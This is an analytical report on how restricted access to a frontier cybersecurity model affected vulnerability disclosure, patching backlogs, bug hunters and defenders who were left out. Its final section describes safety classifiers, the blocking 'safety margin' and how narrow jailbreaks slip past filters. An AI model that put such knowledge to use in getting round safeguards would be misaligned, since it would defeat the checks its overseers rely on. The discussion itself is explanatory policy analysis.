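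Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen such tests into a single index. Its analysis *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had called the two models equal. Epoch AI attributes that view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one partners received, and partly to tests that were too easy to show a difference between the models. On ExploitBench, a newer and harder test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

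Nearly all of these tests measure how well a model exploits a flaw. The best models had nearly maxed out every comparable public test of finding flaws that Epoch AI knew of, and the other evidence was mixed. The most awkward case for Anthropic is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, but only one was real, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI judged that previous models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws matter.

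This split is quite favourable to Anthropic's case for restricting access. If the model advanced greatly in exploitation but only modestly in discovery, then defenders limited to public models lost less than the announcement suggested, while attackers were denied the main advance. Those defenders still lost something, because they too use exploits to confirm flaws.

### The rise in published vulnerabilities

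The number of public CVE records rose steeply after the launch. Epoch AI (2026) counted those rated high or critical at 21 large organisations and found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before the launch was about 490. The first version of the analysis, published on 2 July, put June at more than 3.5 times the previous monthly high, but later corrections to older CVE records reduced that to a little over three times.

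The monthly number of new CVE records kept rising into the autumn. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers every organisation that issues these records, shows 17,223 for November 2026, compared with a monthly average of about 4,000 in 2025. The increase was also visible in monthly software updates. Microsoft's August release alone fixed 418 vulnerabilities, 62 of them critical (Marinho, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*, 2026).

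Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* questioned whether AI had caused a flood. It examined the 100 busiest issuers of CVE records individually and found that only 24 had sped up measurably in the previous 18 months. It also found that the growth rate had already increased in October 2022, and it criticised others for picking out a set of issuers and declaring a spike. That criticism is much weaker now that the total for all issuers has more than doubled since June. The paper's other warning, that people decide what gets a CVE record and their habits change, still holds. In 2024 the Linux project began issuing records for thousands of routine bug fixes, which raised the count without making Linux any less safe.

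The rise also extended far beyond the Glasswing partners. In Mosk's data, the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, published about 340 vulnerabilities a month before the launch and about 1,900 a month from June to September. Over the same period, the total for all issuers rose from about 3,800 a month to 11,200, so these partners account for only about a fifth of the increase. Some of the rest came from organisations that joined the programme in June, and some must have come from people using other AI tools or searching more thoroughly.

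| Vulnerabilities published per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (partner) | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft (partner) | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple (partner) | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Cisco (partner) | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Linux Foundation (partner) | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe (not a launch partner) | 64 | 53 | 144 |
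| Tenda (Chinese) | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Huawei (Chinese) | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Oracle's increase was larger than any partner's. Anyone who simply compared counts from before and after the launch would attribute to Project Glasswing changes that were happening across much of the industry.

### Comparing partners with firms that could not join

Mosk deals with this by using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period. In an invented example, firms with access go from 20 flaws a month to 50, and firms without it go from 10 to 12. The first group's monthly count has multiplied by 2.5 and the second's by 1.2. If both counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate, access explains the ratio between them, which is about 2.1. The method depends on that assumption of equal growth, but it doesn't require the groups to be the same size or to start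 from the same level.

The 13 firms in the group with access are the twelve launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM. The comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, ranging from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap routers. Mosk chose them because none could have obtained the model. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused all its models to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. Some American and European firms, which would be more natural comparisons, may have gained access when the programme expanded in June, and Anthropic did not publish the new members' names. The Chinese firms also make similar products to the partners, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and memory errors make up a similar share of their flaws (41%, against 33% for the partners).

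The study follows each firm monthly from October 2025 to September 2026 and estimates

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access,

where N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products published that month, and access equals one for partners once they have the model. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences between firms, such as size. The month effect absorbs anything that moved all firms together. What remains is β, the extra growth at firms with access. Mosk's estimate is 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 229%, so the study is much surer that there was an increase than of its size.

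The main estimate implies about 36 more vulnerabilities a month for a typical partner, which had been publishing 29. The partners' raw average rose by more than that, to about 116 a month, because Microsoft and Google had by far the largest increases and the main estimate gives every firm equal weight. An alternative calculation using the counts themselves estimates a roughly threefold effect.

The increase included serious flaws. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities, those that would do more damage than the median one, rose to about two and a half times their former level, or 23 more per firm each month. Flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without an account or any help from the victim roughly doubled. Mosk also checked whether the model was finding only memory errors, which suit AI best because the program crashes and so confirms the flaw. Memory errors doubled, but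 flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on what a user is allowed to do, rose by about as much.

The dates in the CVE records suggest that partners were not just clearing a backlog of old reports. An issuer reserves an identifier once it has accepted or confirmed a flaw, and the median time from reservation to publication at partner firms fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not increase. The dates aren't conclusive, because a firm that finds a flaw itself may reserve the identifier only when the patch is ready.

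The most direct sign of the model's effect is the rise in vulnerabilities found by partners' own staff. The average partner published about 4 of these a month before it had access and 32 afterwards. This rise accounts for about a third of the total increase, or two-fifths if it includes flaws that a firm's advisory lists without crediting anyone.

### Repair times

Finding eight times as many flaws internally could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk checked for this using the records of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records when it does so. Relative to other firms, partners took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported this way. Their repairs may have become faster, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

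The median time for Debian, Red Hat and other Linux distributors to ship a fix for a flaw in partners' software also stayed at one day. These distributors package Linux software for their users, and their security teams did not have the model.

Both measures cover only flaws that have been fixed or published, so a flaw reported in June and still open in October does not lengthen the average. Mosk also points out that the estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while the partners had reported more than 10,000 serious finds after one month. The study therefore shows that the disclosed flaws did not overload the system, but it does not establish what happened to the much larger number still undisclosed.

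### Bug hunters who moved elsewhere

Large software companies also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. About 7,200 people and teams outside the partner firms earned credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. From April 2026, those who specialised in partners' products were competing with the partners' own teams, which had a better tool than outsiders could get.

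Mosk followed these researchers month by month and compared them by whose code they had worked on in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it, but nearly two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Researchers stayed in the market. They were as likely as before to be active in any given month, and their total output, if anything, rose.

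Yet outside reports to the partners as a whole tripled, from 18 to 54 per firm each month. The two findings are consistent because the increase came mostly from newcomers, people with no credits in 2024, while the 57% decline was among established specialists. That decline was small in absolute terms. The 981 researchers who had done more than half their work on partners' code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, or around 40 fewer a month in total. The decline may also have begun earlier, since the number of flaws they reported in partners' code was already falling gradually during 2025.

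The study counts credited flaws, so it can't show whether these people worked longer for the same result or earned less. Mosk suspects that the rewards fell, because companies have been cutting or changing what they pay.

### Attacks on partners' products

Publishing a vulnerability also helps attackers, so a doubling of disclosures could have led to more attacks. To check for this, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the other by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data.

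Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of partners' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication (zero-days in the narrow sense) fell by about 70%.

These shares can fall because firms publish more flaws, even if attackers exploit just as many. If a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers exploit 2 of them, the share is 2%. If it then publishes 250 and attackers still exploit 2, the share drops to 0.8%. Something close to this happened. Of the vulnerabilities the partners published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The number of zero-days, about four a month, did not change significantly either.

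The zero-day share falls almost automatically because of how flaws are found. Many zero-days become public because somebody noticed an attack, whereas a company that scans its own code finds flaws without one. Adding many scanned flaws to the total lowers the zero-day share even if attackers carry on as before. If partners were first to find the flaws that attackers would have used, the number of zero-days should drop, but so far it hasn't.

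It may be too early to see a fall in zero-days. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the exploits they used between April and September, and with only four zero-days a month, even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year. The other counts are also imprecise. The estimates for exploitation within three months are compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40%, and those for exploitation within one month are compatible with a doubling. Mosk describes the fall in the share as suggestive rather than established.

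The absence of extra attacks is informative because the additional flaws looked dangerous. A standard scoring system that predicts whether attackers will exploit a vulnerability gave the new ones about the same scores as the old. The number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two-thirds. Attackers had more flaws and exploit code available but, as far as anyone has detected, didn't use them. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable targets.

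VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from a similar fact, suggesting that the danger was overstated. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE records, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic's own discoveries, and attackers had exploited two of them. But exploitation would also be low if important flaws had been found in time, and the count omits everything that partners found in their own products.

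### How far the comparison can be trusted

No single company accounts for the whole result, even though the group with access has only 13 firms. When Mosk leaves out one firm at a time, the estimated increase stays between about 100% and 139%. Mosk also still finds an effect with statistical tests designed for small groups and, as expected, finds none when the launch date is falsely set a year earlier, in April 2025.

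A more serious difficulty is that Anthropic chose some of the largest and best-staffed software companies in the world as partners, and they might have pulled ahead in 2026 anyway as AI tools improved. The test using a false launch date doesn't rule this out, because the tools of 2025 were much weaker. Chinese firms were shut out of both the restricted model and Anthropic's public models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. When Mosk allows for a separate change in February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%. Even then, the two effects are hard to separate, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, before its official launch.

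Outside reports support the same conclusion. Individual researchers with no stated employer and no access to the model reported about 11 flaws per partner each month before the launch and 33 afterwards. Mosk's 120% figure includes those reports, but Mythos Preview cannot have found the flaws in them. Something else was therefore also raising the partners' numbers, most likely the public AI models and the excitement about bug-hunting.

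Chinese disclosure rules could also bias the comparison. Since 2021, software makers in China have had to report flaws to the government within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Strict rules don't bias the comparison if they stay the same, but a tightening in April 2026 would have made the partners look better than they were. Mosk found no sign of tightening. Chinese firms published 62 of their own vulnerabilities a month after the launch, up from 46, and more independent researchers earned credit for flaws in Chinese products. However, one private issuer that handles many Chinese products published far fewer records from May to July, which would exaggerate the partners' lead in those months. Nobody can rule out that the authorities withheld some flaws from public databases. Many of the 267 firms are also tiny, but the estimate is still about 90% when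 Mosk keeps only the 27 best-known ones.

Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five big banks. Relative to these firms, the partners' disclosures rose about 40%, which was significant only at the 10% level in the study's main test. Much of the gap between this and the 120% increase relative to Chinese firms may come from timing. The comparison with firms outside China has to stop in May, before the programme expanded, so it covers only two months of access. Relative to Chinese firms, partners' disclosures were also only about 27% above their February level in the first month and 68% in the second, and the larger increases came later.

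Some of the 26 in the comparison group may also have had the model all along, because Anthropic did not name the other organisations it admitted in April. If so, the 40% is too low. For the later months, the estimate of the model's effect is too high, because the Chinese firms lacked several American models at once. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and OpenAI had its own programme for defenders.

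The 120% figure is therefore best read as the advantage of having Mythos Preview and the other American models over having none of them. The 40% and 63% figures are better estimates for Mythos Preview alone, though both have weaknesses. An effect of that size would still be substantial for one tool in a few months, and it would fit Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

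### The cost to firms left out

Mosk's study compares firms that had the model with firms that did not, so it measures only the defenders' gain from access. It cannot show what attackers would have done with the model if anyone could have bought it. It also does not compare restricted release with general release, and the Chinese firms provide no evidence on that question, because Anthropic's terms would have excluded them from a general release as well.

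The 26 large firms outside China give a rough idea of what the excluded defenders missed, since most of them could have bought access in a general release. Together they published about 200 vulnerabilities a month before the launch. If the model would have raised that by 40%, as it seems to have done for partners, the restriction prevented about 80 disclosures a month in April and May. The true figure could be lower, because the public would have received a version with filters and few firms would have had Anthropic's free credits. It could also be higher, because the effect on partners grew over time. Smaller firms and volunteer projects might have gained less from the model if they had nobody to run it.

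The bug hunters who moved away from partners' code made up for only a little of this. Before the launch, the 981 specialists reported about 20 flaws a month in other companies' products outside China. Multiplying that rate by nearly two and a half adds around 30 a month, spread over thousands of firms.

Any harm from the missing disclosures depends on whether attackers found the same flaws in the meantime. Attackers weren't using most of the flaws that partners found with the model. If the undiscovered flaws at Adobe or Oracle were similar, leaving them in place for a few more months probably led to few attacks. Neither supporters nor critics of restriction can yet point to attacks that the head start prevented or allowed.

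The products left out could matter more over a longer period. The vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals infect in large numbers and use together to launch further attacks. Public evidence that these vulnerabilities have been exploited appears a median of 175 days after they are published, compared with the same day for partners' products, so six months of data would miss much of the damage. Some of the victims would be outside China.

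## Repair capacity and the defenders left outside

Finding a vulnerability protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its models found in open-source projects, and maintainers had released fixes for 629. Companies searching their own code fixed flaws much faster. How much a defender gains from a stronger model therefore depends partly on whether that defender can fix the flaws the model finds.

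### From a finding to an installed fix

A flaw reported by a model is only a candidate until somebody reproduces it, decides whether an attacker could use it, judges how serious it is and checks that no fix exists already. For Anthropic's scans of open-source software, six outside security firms do most of this work and write the reports. On its tracking dashboard, Anthropic (2026) calls human review the "rate limiting step". By early November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, about one in six. They had confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates of bugs already reported, and some were flaws that Anthropic had lacked the capacity to report.

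The checking is slow partly because AI tools tend to report bugs when users ask for them, even when there are none. CyberScoop quotes Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, who thinks AI scanners have "made it worse" for the people who must prove that a bug is exploitable. The reports are often full of speculation that a person has to follow up. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which thousands of raw findings were narrowed to 99 checked reports for six projects.

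The maintainer then has to understand the report, write or review a fix, and make sure it breaks nothing else. Software companies have paid staff to do this, but open-source projects often rely on volunteers. Several of these volunteers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

Incorrect reports also take up maintainers' time. According to VulnCheck, of 34 published Anthropic reports about curl, the data-transfer program, the maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl's maintainers say they face an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, so since 26 October they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, which anyone can read before a fix exists (Cornelißen).

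A finished fix still has to reach a release. Developers usually repair the main version of the code first, then must copy the fix into the older versions that people run, which is called backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews a researcher who looks for fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Finding these gaps used to be very hard but is now easy, and attackers can look for them too because open-source code is public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, so projects need to patch and release faster.

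Finally, users have to install the update. A hospital or water company must test it first, and may have to take a system out of service to apply it. This caution is reasonable. Ee and Kraprayoon recall the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey of 150 respondents from organisations that run industrial control systems. Only 15% of the organisations applied patches monthly or more often. Asked what held them back, 48% of respondents named a shortage of staff or expertise and 47% named worries about downtime. Some industrial equipment is so old that its developer no longer issues patches, so a newly discovered flaw in it may never be fixed.

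Attackers have become quicker. IAPS cites data in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The latest figure exaggerates the change because it can't include flaws disclosed this year that attackers will first exploit later. But even an average of 23 days is far too short for an operator that installs patches once a quarter.

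### Repairs in spring and autumn

Anthropic's dashboard is the best public record of repairs to flaws that AI has found in open-source software. A message on a mailing list run by the software security project Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures from 22 May, which can be compared with those from November.

| Flaws found by Anthropic's models in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
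|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

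That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the usual outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Some of these will be false alarms. Other reports describe real bugs that a maintainer may reasonably leave alone, such as those in code that attackers can't normally reach. Many reports were also recent. If all 629 patches had fixed flaws that an outside firm had checked, maintainers would have repaired about a third of the checked flaws reported to them. The true share is lower, since some of the patches must have been for unchecked reports.

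By May, 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported were patched. Anthropic expected many more patches because most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure period. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but such an average usually leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

VulnCheck gives a much lower figure, 217 fixes among 37,966 findings (0.6%), and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen traced the difference to two separate measures on Anthropic's site. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck's denominator is also unfair to the maintainers, because they had not been told about most of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic is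 responsible for the delay before a report is sent, and that delay is part of the problem.

VulnCheck counted two findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in early September and about 1,670 by November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect bookkeeping. Still, other people had found many of the same bugs. VulnCheck reports that the security firm AISLE discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Duplicates waste effort, but they also indicate that someone else may find a flaw while it waits in a private queue.

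Repairs went much faster where the finder owned the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, without going through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. These customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Mozilla, which had access to Mythos Preview, fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla had connected the model to existing systems for testing, removing duplicates, checking patches and preparing releases. This fits Mosk's finding that the large partner firms did not become slower at repairs.

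Small open-source projects can also respond well. Cornelißen's scanning project has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, checking each one first and sending evidence that the maintainer could follow. The maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small, the figures come from Cornelißen, and the flaws may have been easier to fix. But the result suggests that maintainers can deal with AI findings when somebody else has checked them and the number is manageable.

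### Why wider access can lengthen the queue

Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of finding a possible flaw from the cost of everything that follows. In their model, the cost of each accepted fix is

(G + V + R + T) / (number of candidates × share that are real),

where G is the cost of generating the candidates, V of checking them, R of preparing fixes and evidence, and T of the maintainers' own review and release work.

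Cheaper discovery does little to lower the cost of a fix, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $10 each, and half are real. Checking each candidate takes three hours, and preparing, reviewing and releasing a fix takes eight hours for each real flaw. At $100 an hour for skilled work, labour costs $700,000 and the model costs $10,000, so each fix costs $1,420. A free model would reduce that only to $1,400.

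A more accurate model lowers the cost of each fix, but it can also create more work for maintainers. If 90% of the candidates were real, less of the checking would be wasted, and each fix would cost about $1,140. Maintainers would also have 900 flaws to fix instead of 500, which would raise the repair work from 4,000 hours to 7,200. Unless somebody pays for the additional hours, the extra flaws would wait to be fixed.

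The effects of wider access therefore depend on who gets it. A company that scans its own products has engineers who can fix the bugs it finds. An outside researcher who scans someone else's project mostly gives the maintainers more bugs to fix, unless the report includes a tested patch. When many people run similar models on the same popular projects, maintainers also receive several reports of the same bug.

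The queue of unrepaired flaws matters most if attackers learn of new flaws faster than anyone repairs them. Flaws that attackers would never have found do little harm while unrepaired, though sorting through them can delay more urgent repairs. Restricting access may give maintainers a little more time, but it does not remove the problem, because defenders and attackers can find many of the same flaws with public models.

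AI could eventually shorten the queue if it took over more of the checking and repair. Anthropic already includes a patch or temporary workaround with its reports where it can. But Ee and Kraprayoon judged in June that frontier models were much better at speeding up discovery than patch development. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% this year, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic says it is still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what the models find.

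Anthropic reports that independent rediscovery of flaws is rising as models improve, and it has shortened its disclosure deadlines in response. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45 days, down from 90 days for both. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will also share full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, instead of 45.

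Shorter deadlines make sense for maintainers who can work faster under pressure. If a volunteer is already behind, a shorter deadline may only make the flaw public before there is a fix. A factory that installs patches every three months could be exposed for two months after the technical details come out. Anthropic says it will agree separate timelines with software makers where a flaw can't be fixed quickly, including in critical infrastructure. It also promises to agree a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

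### Defenders without access, and the help they received

Open-source maintainers were not wholly excluded from Project Glasswing. The Linux Foundation, a launch partner, argued in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that giving maintainers the model would help them handle a growing load of AI-written bug reports and attacks. But outsiders couldn't tell how many of the unnamed organisations in the April group were open-source projects, and most maintainers had to wait for someone else to scan their code.

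Hospitals and utilities were largely absent at first. The big manufacturers of the industrial control equipment that runs power grids and water plants, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, were apparently absent too (IAPS). A hospital without the source code of its medical devices could do little to repair them, so its suppliers' absence may have mattered more than its own. The June expansion partly filled this gap, and Anthropic picked 11 firms for its October programme to defend industrial systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

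Cost was also a problem for small firms and independent researchers, because Mythos Preview was about five times as expensive to run as Claude Opus 4.6. IAPS thought researchers were unlikely to spend thousands of dollars looking for bugs in projects that pay little or nothing for reports. It also pointed out that anyone who found a serious flaw could earn more by selling it to a broker or a criminal.

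AI companies have mostly tried to help by offering credits for using their models. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits in April and added $35 million in August through a Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also mentions support for Akrites and Gold Eagle, two joint efforts to fix vulnerabilities. In September, OpenAI offered cyber defenders $1 billion in credits. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented the offer as help for those who could not afford Daybreak.

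It is unclear how much of this money defenders have used, or how much went to small organisations. A credit offer sets only the maximum amount of free use, so the $1 billion offered could pay for much less scanning than that figure suggests. Credits also mainly cover work that was already cheap. In the invented example above, they would cover $10,000 of a $710,000 bill. They are worth more to a project that uses the model to sort reports and draft patches, but somebody still has to review the results.

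There is some evidence of demand for the free scans. Maintainers asked for some of the unreviewed reports that Anthropic sent them, and in October the company launched a regular service, OSS Scanner, for established projects that matter to security. Projects that join get the strongest models' findings without waiting for human review, but have to do the checking themselves. Anthropic says on its *OSS Scanner* page that many projects are already overwhelmed, and that the service is for those that can keep up with verified serious reports. The projects with the least spare time are therefore the least able to benefit. Anthropic separately offers eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription, and since May it has worked with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process bug reports.

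### Do developers pick winners?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that restricted release favours some defenders over others. Attackers will keep looking for flaws whether or not a bank or hospital has the best tools, and R Street believes they already have open-weight models that can find many of the same bugs as the restricted models. With equal access, defenders should have the advantage, because they can scan their own source code and permanently fix the flaws they find, while attackers can only exploit flaws that remain. Large, well-known companies received access first. R Street expects firms in such a system to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists that they would otherwise spend on better security.

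Axios describes the same concern from inside the industry, where some security companies now have tools that their rivals can't buy. The lobbying for access to Mythos Preview is the sort of behaviour R Street predicts. Axios suggests watching whether the companies with access go on to build products that others can't match. Repair counts can't show this because they measure flaws rather than sales.

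R Street's evidence about attackers is weaker. R Street cites tests by AISLE in which all eight models, one of them very small and cheap, detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. But AISLE gave the models the relevant code. Finding that code in a whole operating system is harder, and building a working exploit is harder still.

Anthropic responds to the charge of favouritism by saying that its first partners make software that everyone else depends on. Fixing a flaw in that software reduces the risk for every organisation that uses it, including those with no security staff. On this view, a small firm gains more from a safer browser, operating system and cloud provider than from access to a model that it has no staff to run.

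The repair evidence supports this reply for some kinds of software. Cloudflare can fix its own servers, which protects its customers without their doing anything. Browser updates also reach most people with little effort. The reply is much less convincing for industrial systems, where most operators take longer than a month to install a patch, and for open-source components, where most of the reported flaws have no known patch. Even after a project repairs a component, companies that have built it into their own products must update those products too.

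The same evidence limits how far R Street's complaint applies. Restricted release probably did the most harm to companies that were not selected but write their own software and employ engineers to repair it. They could have fixed what a stronger model found, as Claude Security's customers did, though that example also shows how much they could already do with a public model. Early access to Mythos Preview might only have given an overworked volunteer a longer list of bugs. Hospitals and water companies needed money and staff to install the patches that already existed.

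A developer that wants quick repairs has good reason to give access to organisations with large security teams, which needed help least. IAPS recommends that the US government follow Germany's Sovereign Tech Resilience programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws in open-source software and maintainers for fixing them.

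## Vetting and safety filters in everyday security work

Most defenders were not part of Project Glasswing. They either used generally released models, where a safety classifier might interrupt their ordinary work, or applied to a vetted-access programme and waited for an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a lot about their rules, but much less about how often their filters block harmless security work or how long applicants wait.

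### From request to answer

Suppose a company's security analyst finds a suspicious program on a server, attaches it to a message and asks Claude Opus 5.5, a generally released model, how the program survives a restart. Safety classifiers automatically check the request and, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, everything else the model reads, including attached files, web search results and saved memory. A phrase inside the program could therefore set off a classifier even if the analyst's question was harmless.

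If the classifiers flag nothing, Opus 5.5 answers. If they flag the request as risky cybersecurity work, Anthropic's system by default passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and notifies the analyst. The conversation then stays with Opus 4.8 until the analyst switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the same filter again. Opus 4.8 also has its own filters, which may block the request too. Classifiers can also cut off an answer partway through.

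Companies that build Claude into their own software get no automatic switch unless they set one up. When the model stops, their program receives an ordinary success code with a note giving the reason. An automated security agent could stall with nobody watching.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol. It added classifiers that monitor the model as it works, and it lets users resend a blocked prompt to a weaker model. OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledged that they can hinder harmless users. The increase could come from better detection, broader blocking or both, so it is weak evidence of the safeguards' accuracy.

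Developers also train models to refuse some requests. This training is separate from the classifiers, so a model can still refuse requests from a vetted user whose classifiers have been switched off.

### The safety margin

Making a classifier stricter means it lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request therefore has to look very clearly safe to get through.

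Suppose 100 out of 10,000 security requests are dangerous. A lenient filter might stop 90 of them along with 200 harmless requests, while a strict filter might stop 99 along with 2,000 harmless requests. The strict filter would catch nine more dangerous requests but block 1,800 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attacker could have done if those nine requests had been answered.

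Blocking a wide margin of nearly harmless requests also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for one narrow kind of request, and a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the nearly harmless requests in that margin. Anthropic put the jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category.

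Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model. In July, Anthropic published the four categories it trains the model's classifiers to sort security requests into.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, hiding an attack from antivirus software, sabotaging a power grid | Block everything |
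| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
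| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, reading logs, responding to an intrusion, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, with occasional false positives |

Anthropic admits that the boundaries are rough. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software to test the software. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they appear so often in real attacks.

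Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities as high-risk or low-risk depending on what other companies' models can do. If many available models could find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix it too. This rule is sensible, since blocking such a search would hinder defenders without denying attackers anything, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows at the time of the request which flaws the search will find. As rival models improve, the rule should allow more of this work.

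### What "fewer than 5% of sessions" leaves out

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's early data showed that the classifiers moved users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so the rate for security workers may be higher.

Suppose security workers account for 5,000 of 100,000 sessions, and the classifiers interrupt 60% of their sessions and 1% of everyone else's. That makes 3,000 interrupted security sessions and 950 others, or just under 4% of the total. The company can truthfully report a figure below 5% while security workers lose the stronger model in 60% of their sessions. If security work made up less than 5% of all sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every security session and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

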